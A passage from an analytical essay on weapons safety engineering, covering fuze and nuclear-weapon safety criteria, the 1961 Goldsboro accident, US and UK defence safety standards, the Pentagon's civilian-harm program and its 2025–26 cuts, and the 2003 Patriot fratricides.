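and the design just meets the limit of one in a million. AECL did nearly the opposite with the Therac-25, when it trusted the software and left out independent barriers. Redington thinks that a fault tree depending on probabilities below 10⁻¹² misses the point of the analysis. Even a careful one is never complete, because safety-critical systems keep failing through mechanisms that nobody had imagined, most of them involving people.

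### A fuze on the SIL scale

Siebold and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute EMI in Germany, wanted to use IEC 61508 to meet the fuze standards. They treated each fuze safety feature as an IEC safety function and asked which SIL it would need.

Suppose that a munition spends ten years in storage, and that the probability of unintended arming over the whole period may not exceed one in a million. Siebold and colleagues round a year up to 10,000 hours:

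10⁻⁶ ÷ 100,000 hours = 10⁻¹¹ per hour

The strictest grade, SIL 4, ends at 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the scale continued in the same steps, the fuze would need "SIL 6", or "SIL 5" if its one-in-a-million limit were counted per demand instead of per hour. IEC does not let designers claim either level for a single electronic system, so they need at least two independent ones. The fuze standards contain the same requirement, a lesson learned from soldiers' deaths decades before the SIL scale existed.

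The choice of unit matters even more after firing, before the shell reaches safe separation. If that takes one second, the permitted one-in-a-thousand chance of early arming equals 3.6 failures per hour, far too many for any SIL. Counted per demand, the same requirement is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An hourly rate makes little sense for a single one-second event, so the per-demand figure is the better guide here.

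Siebold and colleagues conclude that engineers can apply IEC 61508 to fuzing systems, and report that it was already in use for German weapon systems. They are right, provided the hazardous event is unintended arming or functioning. DIN also lists a project, begun in August 2024, to develop a version of the standard for the defence industry, starting with a part that sets out the framework.

One of their rules also applies beyond fuzes. They call a function that serves a purpose other than safety a "comfort function." Engineers who cannot separate a comfort function from a safety function must treat it as a safety function too. For example, if a chip that keeps a fuze inactive also stores a maintenance log, a bug in the logging code could corrupt the safety code. The engineers would have to develop both with the same rigor or move the log to another chip.

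The rule adds little work when the extra function is a maintenance log, but a great deal when it is the function the customer is paying for. Fuze designers avoid this extra work because they can separate firing from safety in time as well as in hardware. The safety features operate before safe separation, and the firing function operates afterwards. In a product that does its useful and protective work at the same time with the same components, the rule would make the entire product a safety function, and engineers would have to prove all of it to the strictest grade.

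### Always and never

Failing to detonate and detonating at the wrong time are both more serious for nuclear weapons than for other munitions. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule".

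Any device added to prevent an accidental explosion can also fail during authorised use and turn the weapon into a dud, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of US nuclear weapons as complete systems. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensors to missile warheads that would confirm a real flight, but the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Calling the sensors "goofproofers" did not help Sandia's case with Air Force officers, who replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The Sandia veteran William Stevens describes this exchange in a history published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets government records declassified.

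In the first years of the nuclear age, preventing an unintended nuclear explosion was simple. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb shortly before use. Without its capsule, a bomb could burn or explode in a crash but could not produce a nuclear explosion, so it had a true safe state. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the material inside at the factory. Sealed weapons were ready sooner and exposed workers to less radiation. They also made missile warheads possible, since nobody can insert a capsule in flight.

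Weapons kept ready for use no longer had a safe state, only a probability of accidental detonation. A 1959 Sandia study, summarized in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), called the safety of such weapons "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The military had already tried to estimate what risk the public would accept. Weaver describes a study that assumed people would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a limit of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for the less powerful atomic bombs. This is IEC's idea of tolerable risk, with the military guessing at society's values.

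### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons.

As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out one bomb's arming pin, which the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit with a cord. The bomb's internal power came on as it dropped, its pressure switches detected the descent, its parachute opened, and its timer ran. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because the crew had left one switch, controlled from the cockpit, at "safe". By Weaver's count, the breakup and the fall had defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms.

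The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. The National Security Archive reports that the impact turned this bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed for detonation. A crash could therefore arm the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a film that Sandia made for its own staff. One engineer in it says that "the bomb worked exactly like designed", while others could say just as accurately that every switch but one had operated. The film also mentions some 30 incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many of these switches were in service and for how long, but the incidents do suggest that luck played a part. In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones complained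 that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe.

The Goldsboro accident showed that multiplying failure probabilities is misleading when one event can cause several failures. If an analyst had given each of the three defeated mechanisms a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, multiplying them would have given one in a billion. That figure would have been worthless, because the aircraft's breakup both pulled the pin and dropped the bomb, and the drop then operated the remaining mechanisms. The STANAG 4187 rule against arming by any single credible circumstance is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

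The bomb's sensors had not malfunctioned either, since they were designed to recognize a bomb falling from an aircraft and one was falling. The accident differed from an attack because the crew had not ordered one, and the cockpit switch was the only device left that indicated this.

### From probabilities to principles

By the late 1960s, different agencies were calculating nuclear safety in incompatible ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. Nobody could be sure whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In March 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske settled the matter in a letter that Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes:

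- In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it may not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

Walske also required weapons to be "one-point safe". If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Defense still uses all three criteria. The two in the letter apply only until the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which Walske took to be the acceleration of launch, so they stop applying at much the same kind of stage as the limits for fuzes.

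Applied to a whole arsenal, the numbers are consistent with each other. For 10,000 weapons that each last ten years, the normal limit gives

10,000 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per year

The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980, about one a year, so the limit for accidents also comes to roughly one in a million per year if each accident exposes one weapon. (Some exposed more. The bombers that crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 carried four each.)

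The accident record could not show whether any weapon met these limits. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but 32 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about 9 percent per accident, which is about 90,000 times the limit. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests because many of the early bombs had no nuclear material inside. Laboratory tests could not settle the question either. Wolfgang notes that proving a one-in-a-million failure rate for a component would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves would ever need.

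Sandia's engineers therefore studied how components behave in accidents and were shocked by the results. In fires, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Impacts could force switches closed. The engineers displayed the ruined hardware in a room they called the "burned board room" and set out to design weapons that would respond predictably even in accidents nobody had foreseen. Their approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, rests on three principles.

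Isolation means putting the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The barrier needs an opening for the genuine arming signal, so the design also relies on incompatibility, which Sandia National Laboratories defines as using energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". Many older safety switches moved when they received 28 volts, the aircraft's own supply voltage, so a loose wire could arm a bomb. Newer switches respond only to a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Because no barrier survives every fire, engineers add inoperability, which means that a component essential to detonation fails permanently before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares this component to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which has to melt long before the steel around it.

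As in a fuze, engineers combine two independent safety subsystems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, so that the chance of both failing is one in a million. In current US weapons, one of the two required signals must come from a person, and the weapon cannot store it. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's proper flight path. An accident like Goldsboro might reproduce part of that flight path, but it could not supply the human signal.

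The principles let engineers test narrow questions, such as whether one part melts before another, instead of trying to answer the impossible question of how often weapons explode in accidents of every kind. This is an improvement, but it does not yield a measured probability. It also still depends on the two subsystems failing independently, which Weaver concedes is harder to ensure as complexity grows.

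Getting the new designs into service took decades. A review in the 1970s found that engineers could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was under some accident conditions. Senior officials reasoned that no accidental detonation had yet occurred, and settled for more studies and gradual improvement. According to Stevens, some officials reacted angrily when Sandia showed its burned boards at the Pentagon. Only half the stockpile had the new protection by 1990. That year, after pressure from Congress and a report in the *Washington Post*, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned loading one type of missile, whose safety was in doubt, onto alert bombers in peacetime.

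### Codes for permission

The safety principles protect only against accidents. A thief, unlike lightning, might try a second pattern after the first one fails. To stop deliberate misuse, the United States added permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code.

The US government ordered the deployment of permissive action links in June 1962. They are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops acting on their own or under pressure, and allies (Bellovin, 2004). Allies were the original reason, because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons on their territory and was about to train their forces to use them.

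The Department of Defense treats these links as part of "use control", separate from safety. Use control also covers the codes that missile and submarine crews must receive from outside before they can launch. Not every weapon has the same features, but some can damage their own critical parts when they sense tampering. A related security rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. The requirement that weapons always work when properly ordered limits all of these measures, since a crew that cannot get its code cannot carry out a genuine order.

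A code turns permission into a signal that a circuit can detect, as it detects acceleration. This is a solution to the problem that Goldsboro revealed, but the circuit detects only that someone has entered the correct code. It cannot detect whether the order was lawful or whether the president who gave it had received a false warning of attack.

### What a working weapon is allowed to do

Fuze safety has three advantages that other dangerous products may lack. First, use is rare. A shell can lie in storage for ten years and fly for less than a minute, so its safety features can keep it inactive for nearly its whole life without stopping the army from firing it when needed. Second, the harm comes from a single event, and engineers can list the steps that lead to it. Third, a launch has physical effects that sensors can detect before the shell detonates. Nuclear weapons share these advantages,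 and their owners can accept far more elaborate checks because they hope never to use the weapons.

A fuze's safety analysis leaves out the harm the fuze is meant to cause. Redington describes a fuze's fault tree as "not concerned with functioning as intended". In *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the US standard, the failure rates cover the time from manufacture to safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". If gunners shell a school they have mistaken for a barracks, and the fuze arms at the right distance and fires on impact, this does not count as a failure in the safety assessment.

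A fuze engineer could fairly reply that a device in the nose of a shell cannot detect who is in a building. Commanders choose the target, with advice from military lawyers. This division of labor is sensible, and engineers do consider some bystanders. Häring, Voss and Aschmoneit (2012) presented a tool for calculating the risk of firing over one's own troops, third parties and settlements, for example when soldiers defend a camp close to a village. The tool covers people under the shell's path, whom nobody is trying to hit, but not people at the target.

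The Department of Defense defines nuclear weapon safety as preventing a nuclear detonation under all circumstances "except when directed by the President". A bomb that destroyed a city on the president's order would have met every criterion in Walske's letter. Few people would put the yearly probability of nuclear war as low as one in a million, so the criteria almost certainly address the smaller part of the danger.

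### When the fuze does not fire

Preventing a fuze from arming by accident is difficult because the fuze must still arm at every genuine launch, and each added safety feature is another way for it to fail to do so. If two features each independently fail to respond to 1 percent of launches, about 2 percent of the munitions never arm (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199). That rate gives a single missile a small chance of being wasted, but a cluster munition that scatters 600 small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area would leave about 12 unexploded on the ground, before counting those that fail for other reasons.

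A munition that doesn't explode is in its safe state for the gunner, but it is an unsupervised hazard for a farmer who plows into it years later. Human Rights Watch (2026) compares such duds to landmines, which keep injuring and killing people until somebody finds and destroys them. The limits in MIL-STD-1316 cover arming and firing too early, so a dud does not count against them. The US Army leaves unexploded munitions to a separate board, which also considers reliability.

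MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, reports that teams found and destroyed more than 85,000 unexploded submunitions in 2025. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), an aid organization, says children are especially vulnerable to those that remain. Countries that have joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions went further than clearing submunitions or improving fuzes and got rid of the weapon, which is inherently safe design in ISO 12100's terms. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that none of the 112 countries that had ratified the treaty had used cluster munitions since its adoption.

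Other countries still use cluster munitions. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total, and 87 percent were civilians. Attacks caused 946 of the recorded casualties, about eight in nine, and remnants caused 117 (Mines Action Canada, 2026). In an attack, the submunitions that kill are the ones whose fuzes work. A single year understates the toll of remnants, which stay dangerous for decades.

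## Defence safety standards: what counts as an accident when harm is intended

Besides fuzes, armed forces buy trucks, radars, aircraft and software, and defence ministries use general standards to manage the safety of all this equipment. The main American one is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its British counterpart is Defence Standard 00-056 (Def Stan 00-056), which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) normally writes into its contracts with suppliers. Both apply to weapons, but their definitions exclude the deaths that a weapon is meant to cause. Unlike the engineer in the air-defence calculation, an engineer applying these standards does not have to choose how to treat those deaths.

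### How the definitions exclude intended harm

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an unplanned event of this kind. The UK Ministry of Defence's *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018), a guide for staff and contractors, quotes a similar definition from Def Stan 00-056, in which an accident is an event or sequence of events "that causes unintended harm".

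Both standards exclude intended deaths, but at different steps. The American standard excludes them in its definition of a hazard, which has to lead to something unplanned. A live warhead is a hazard because it might explode in storage, but its explosion at the target is outside the analysis. The British definition of a hazard covers any situation with the potential to harm people, so a missile flying toward a crewed aircraft surely qualifies. However, the guide warns that risk relates to accidents rather than hazards, and that people often misunderstand this. Since an accident has to be unintended, a missile that hits the right aircraft causes no accident, and the risk is zero however likely the hit.

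There are good practical reasons for this. An engineer can protect the people who load a missile without taking a position on the war, and listing the weapon's purpose as a defect in the hazard log would help nobody. The MOD describes safety management as a way of doing safely what you want to do, rather than avoiding something "just in case it is harmful".

The definitions are less clear about deaths that planners expect but do not want. Suppose that planners bomb an ammunition factory at night, knowing that the explosion will probably kill a watchman. His death might count as unintentional because they did not want it, or as intentional because they went ahead anyway. The deaths of children in a school mistaken for a barracks are also hard to classify, because nobody intended them but the weapon worked as designed. An engineer who wanted to include either case would need information about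 future targets, which bomb designers rarely have.

MIL-STD-882E makes one exception for planned events by including their negative environmental impacts in its definition of a mishap. If every test firing leaves toxic propellant in the soil, engineers have to treat the pollution as a mishap even though they expected it. The 2000 edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), defined a mishap as an unplanned event and had no such exception, but its foreword drew a similar distinction. It committed the department to protecting people from "accidental" death and injury, and to protecting the quality of the environment as far as practical within mission requirements, whether or not the damage was accidental.

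This exception probably has a legal reason, because US federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of their major plans since 1970. It shows that a hazard analysis can include the expected results of normal use, although the Department of Defense included them for soil and water but not for people.

### The risk matrix

Engineers using MIL-STD-882E rate each hazard by the severity of the possible mishap and its probability over the life of an item. There are four categories of severity:

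- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million
- Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000
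- Negligible: anything less

The standard describes the probability levels in words and gives the figures below as an example in an appendix. Together, severity and probability determine the level of risk:

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to below 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
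| Occasional (0.001 to below 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to below 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's acquisition rules, who may accept a risk depends on its level. A program manager can accept low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, can accept serious risks, and the top acquisition official of the relevant military service can accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree.

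Suppose a missile's motor has a one in 10,000 chance of igniting while soldiers load it. The standard classifies death as catastrophic and this probability as remote, so it rates the risk as serious. If a redesign cuts the probability to one in two million, the rating drops to medium and the program manager can accept the risk. The rating can fall further only if the designers eliminate the hazard, and the standard does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as elimination.

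Unlike a SIL calculation, the matrix cannot rule anything out, because a sufficiently senior official can accept even a high risk. Deleting the word "unintentional" from the definition would not stop an army from firing its missiles, but it would make the rating useless. Any weapon in regular use would be rated both catastrophic and frequent, so a rifle and a bomber would get the same score. One acquisition official would have to sign off on every death the weapon would ever cause, without having any authority over whom soldiers fire it at. The matrix would be a poor tool for judging intended harm, so the standard loses little by leaving such harm out.

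### Risk against counter-risk

Engineers can often use accident records to estimate probabilities for equipment in peacetime, but in war the probabilities depend largely on the enemy. For example, a mine exploding under an armored vehicle may set its fuel tank on fire, and the number of such fires depends on how many mines the enemy lays and whether it has worked out which roads the vehicles use. Last month's records are little help if the enemy has since changed its tactics.

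MOD therefore lets assessors ignore frequency when they assess the risks of military operations. They should instead aim to show that the armed forces have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the harmful consequences. This is sensible when an adversary chooses the failures. Moving the fuel tank away from the crew will save lives in a mine explosion, however many mines there are.

The difficulty comes when protective measures compete. Whether a measure is reasonably practicable depends partly on its benefit, which depends on how often it is needed. If a vehicle can carry only one more ton of armor, engineers can put it on the floor against mines or on the sides against rockets. To choose well, they need some idea of which weapon the enemy will use more. If the written assessment ignores frequency, somebody still has to estimate it, probably a commander with an intelligence report.

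MOD's guide also changes what a risk is weighed against. In peacetime, people should face a safety risk only if they can expect a benefit. On operations, the choice may be between "risk against counter-risk", because refusing a mission as unsafe can put other people in danger. Suppose that a helicopter has a worn gearbox that would cause a crash once in 2,000 flights and kill all five people on board. In peacetime, an engineer would ground it. Now suppose that a wounded soldier will almost certainly live if the helicopter fetches him, but has a 30 percent chance of dying if it doesn't:

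expected deaths if it flies = 5 × 1/2,000 = 0.0025

expected deaths if it stays = 0.3

Grounding the helicopter is 120 times as deadly as flying it. The MOD leaves such decisions to operational commanders, outside the safety system for buying equipment. British law partly allows for them through combat immunity, which exempts people engaged in actual fighting from liability for negligence. But the guide warns that nobody can invoke it beforehand to suspend the duty of care.

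Once counter-risk is included, a weapon can become a safety measure. The guide treats the performance and reliability of equipment as part of its safety on operations, and says that forces often need urgently bought equipment to reduce the risks to their own personnel. By this reasoning, an air-defence missile protects the people on the ground, and its failure to launch is a safety failure. This resolves the puzzle of a safety function that stops the missile from launching, but only by counting the danger to one side. The assessment treats the target aircraft's crew as a source of risk and gives no weight to what happens to them.

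### IEC 63187 and the measure of importance

IEC ran into the problem of changing risk when it tried to adapt IEC 61508 for the defence industry. It started the new standard, IEC 63187, in 2018. (The defence project that DIN lists is probably the German side of this work.) During drafting, the working group decided that another version of IEC 61508 would not solve the industry's problems, so it rebuilt the standard on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general standard for systems engineering (designing large systems out of many interacting parts).

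Inge, of Britain's military procurement agency, and Potiron, of the arms maker KNDS France, argue in *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems* (2024) that accidents in modern defence systems can come from interactions between parts that have not failed. They say existing safety standards handle such accidents badly, and that risks also change as forces use a system in different environments. They do not mention the harm that a weapon is meant to cause.

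Two of the changes still affect that harm. Potiron and Inge (2024) point out in *Extending Systems Engineering for Safety-Critical Defence Applications* that the first edition of the new standard will not separate the equipment under control from its safety functions. Designers will set safety objectives for the whole system and each level below it, then meet them through the system's architecture or requirements on its parts, so they won't have to invent a separate safety function to hold back the missile.

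IEC 63187 also replaces SILs with a "measure of importance", which expresses how much the customer cares about a given aspect of the system. The customer and supplier agree on a measure for each detriment (harm to people or some other loss) and for the hazards, objectives and requirements connected with it. The measure can depend on how the system is being used. For example, an interlock might stop a tank's gun from firing while a hatch is open. On a training range, the army might give this interlock the highest importance. In an ambush, the crew could die if the gun won't fire, so the army might care more about being able to override the interlock.

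This flexibility makes the measure harder to check. An outsider can compare a claim of SIL 3 with IEC's published failure rates, but a measure of importance can be interpreted only within the scheme the two parties agreed. Inge and Potiron acknowledge that adoption will depend on showing that workable schemes are possible. Their description of a detriment makes no exception for intended harm, so a customer could choose to include harm to civilians near a target, or even to enemy soldiers. But those people are not parties to the contract, and the supplier has no reason to raise the matter if the customer doesn't.

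The standard is late. Inge and Potiron expected a voting draft in January 2025 and publication in early 2026, but the voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), did not go out until September 5, 2025, and voting closed on November 28. The original plan allowed about a year between the voting draft and publication, so the finished standard could not be expected before late 2026.

### Legal review of new weapons

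Governments have lawyers review the intended effects of weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but its Department of Defense has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

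The reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. A weapon whose fragments are designed not to show up on X-rays would fail, because it makes wounds harder to treat without giving the army any advantage that the law recognizes. An accurate anti-aircraft missile would normally pass, since the law of war permits killing an enemy aircrew.

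This supplies what the safety standards lack, a judgment about which intended injuries are acceptable. It resembles the benefit-risk analysis for a medical device in that respect, although the people injured gain nothing. It doesn't produce a probability or a limit on the number of deaths.

The reviewers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A bomb that passes its legal review can therefore still destroy a school years later. Other rules in the protocol require commanders, in each attack, to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

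Enforcement is weak too. The government that wants a weapon also decides whether it may have it, and need not publish the results of its review. Only a minority of the treaty's members have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure.

Neither check therefore covers civilian deaths caused by a lawful weapon that is working properly. In 2022, the United States tried to extend the engineers' responsibilities to cover some of these deaths.

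### What Change 1 added

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) followed years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. It argues that protecting civilians is both a moral duty and a condition of lasting military success. Most of its 133 actions concerned planning, training and investigations, but one concerned weapon design. It called for the department to update MIL-STD-882E so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that help protect civilians, "such as render safe, pre-planned post-launch abort, and scalable yield" (reproduced in Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*).

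A render-safe feature makes a munition harmless, for instance after it has failed to explode. A post-launch abort lets the operator call off an attack while the weapon is in flight, perhaps by steering it to an empty field chosen beforehand. Scalable yield lets the operator select a smaller explosion for a target close to homes. The limits for fuzes end at safe separation, and these features would extend safety engineering past that point while still letting an army destroy the targets it wanted to. An abort gives a missile a safe state after launch, and choosing a smaller yield is a little like matching a radiation dose to the size of a tumor.

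The department issued the amendment, Change 1, on September 27, 2023, three days before the plan's deadline. According to Hales, it made three substantive additions. The foreword now commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm" as well as protecting its personnel from accidents. The amendment also defines civilian harm, and it adds civilian-harm requirements to a list of example requirements, such as noise standards and pollution rules, that engineers must identify, write into specifications and pass on to subcontractors.

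The definition is broader than that of a mishap. It covers death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, that results from military operations, and it does not contain the word "unintentional". It includes the watchman at the ammunition factory, even though the planners expected his death, and the children in the school, but not enemy soldiers. Both the definition and the new item in the list of requirements are in a part of the standard that binds contractors whenever a contract invokes MIL-STD-882E.

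Change 1 nevertheless did much less than the plan had asked for. The edits that Hales lists include none of the three features. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a presentation by two Pentagon safety officials, describes the same three additions and also mentions none of the features. Under these edits, an engineer has to pass on any civilian-harm requirements that apply to a missile, but does not have to ask whether the missile could have an abort.

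The two accounts also don't mention any change to the definition of a mishap or to the risk matrix, so engineers have a definition of civilian harm but no instructions for rating it. The existing matrix would rate it badly because its top category starts at one death. A bomb likely to kill one bystander would get the same rating as a bomb equally likely to kill fifty.

One argument for Change 1 is that the standard covers trucks as well as torpedoes, so it can hardly require an abort system for everything. A program office that wants one can now make it a civilian-harm requirement, which the standard then applies to suppliers. But this works only if someone in the department writes civilian-harm requirements. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, when DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, described a possible new edition, MIL-STD-882F.

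### The civilian-harm program since 2025

The people best placed to help with such requirements worked in the program that the action plan had created. It had a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose duties included advising on standards and promoting equipment that protects civilians. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the program's staff, keep only a small central office, or abolish the program. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the 65 percent cut to save as much as they could, and two refused all three options. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan) reports that in March 2025 officials told staff the policy office and the center would close.

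Hegseth never announced a formal decision. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. After that, parts of the department stopped funding a shared database, held no more steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. By the plan's final deadline in September 2025, the department had not fully achieved any objective.

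The civilian-protection program shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 such staff and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. That day, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab. Defense One reports that the strike killed more than 100 children, and Iranian health officials cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) put the total death toll above 165.

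According to early accounts of the military's investigation, outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school. If they are right, the weapon hit where it was aimed, and a review of its fuze, motor and guidance would have found nothing wrong. It is unknown whether a full civilian-harm staff would have noticed the school. A connection between the strike and the cuts to the civilian-harm program is plausible, because Central Command had warned in 2025 that the cuts would make misidentifying targets more likely, but the department had not published the investigation by August 2026. The American air campaign in Yemen, which killed 153 civilians in the spring of 2025, is weaker evidence of the cuts' effect, because they had only just begun.

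In a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026) cite two federal statutes that limit what the department can do. One requires a policy on civilian harm, and the other requires the center. The Inspector General warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own policy and recommended a plan to ensure that it met the law. Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, disagreed that the department needed a plan.

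In April 2026, Colby proposed a partial restoration with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the old program. The mildest cut Hegseth offered in 2025 would have kept the same share. Fadel (2026) reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the Pentagon was still considering the idea at the end of August. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation in September when an international group on protecting civilians, which it had helped found, met at NATO headquarters.

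Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E remains in effect, although most of the program has ended. In mid-2026, the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed it as the current version of the Department of Defense standard. A contractor who designs a missile under the standard must therefore still identify the civilian-harm requirements that apply to the missile and pass them on to suppliers. If no office has written any such requirements, the contractor can comply without passing any on.

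## Air defence and autonomous weapons: when the error is the wrong target

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at those that appear hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen.

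The launchers and missiles worked. Each missile armed after launch, as its fuze was meant to, and destroyed what it hit. The deaths still count as mishaps under MIL-STD-882E because nobody intended them. Preventing them would have required changing how the battery decides what to shoot at, and armies buy a Patriot to make that decision quickly.

### The Tornado

The batteries were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reported that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

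Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, the Tornado began its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that this descent matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

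The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Their main check was IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, so the crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

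The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit warnings might not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

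The computer had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew's IFF check added no new information and was not the kind of independent safety feature that fuze designers insist on. As at Goldsboro, one event defeated two protections. IFF can identify a friend that replies, but it cannot distinguish an enemy from a friend whose power supply has failed, because neither replies.

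### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without a second look. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed.

Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

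Better shielding might have prevented the false track, and a better warning light might have revealed the Tornado's dead IFF. These are ordinary reliability problems, and functional safety has methods for them. The broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the automatic mode were different, because they worked as their designers had specified. (Car engineers deal with harm of this sort under a separate heading, the safety of the intended functionality.)

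### Holding fire

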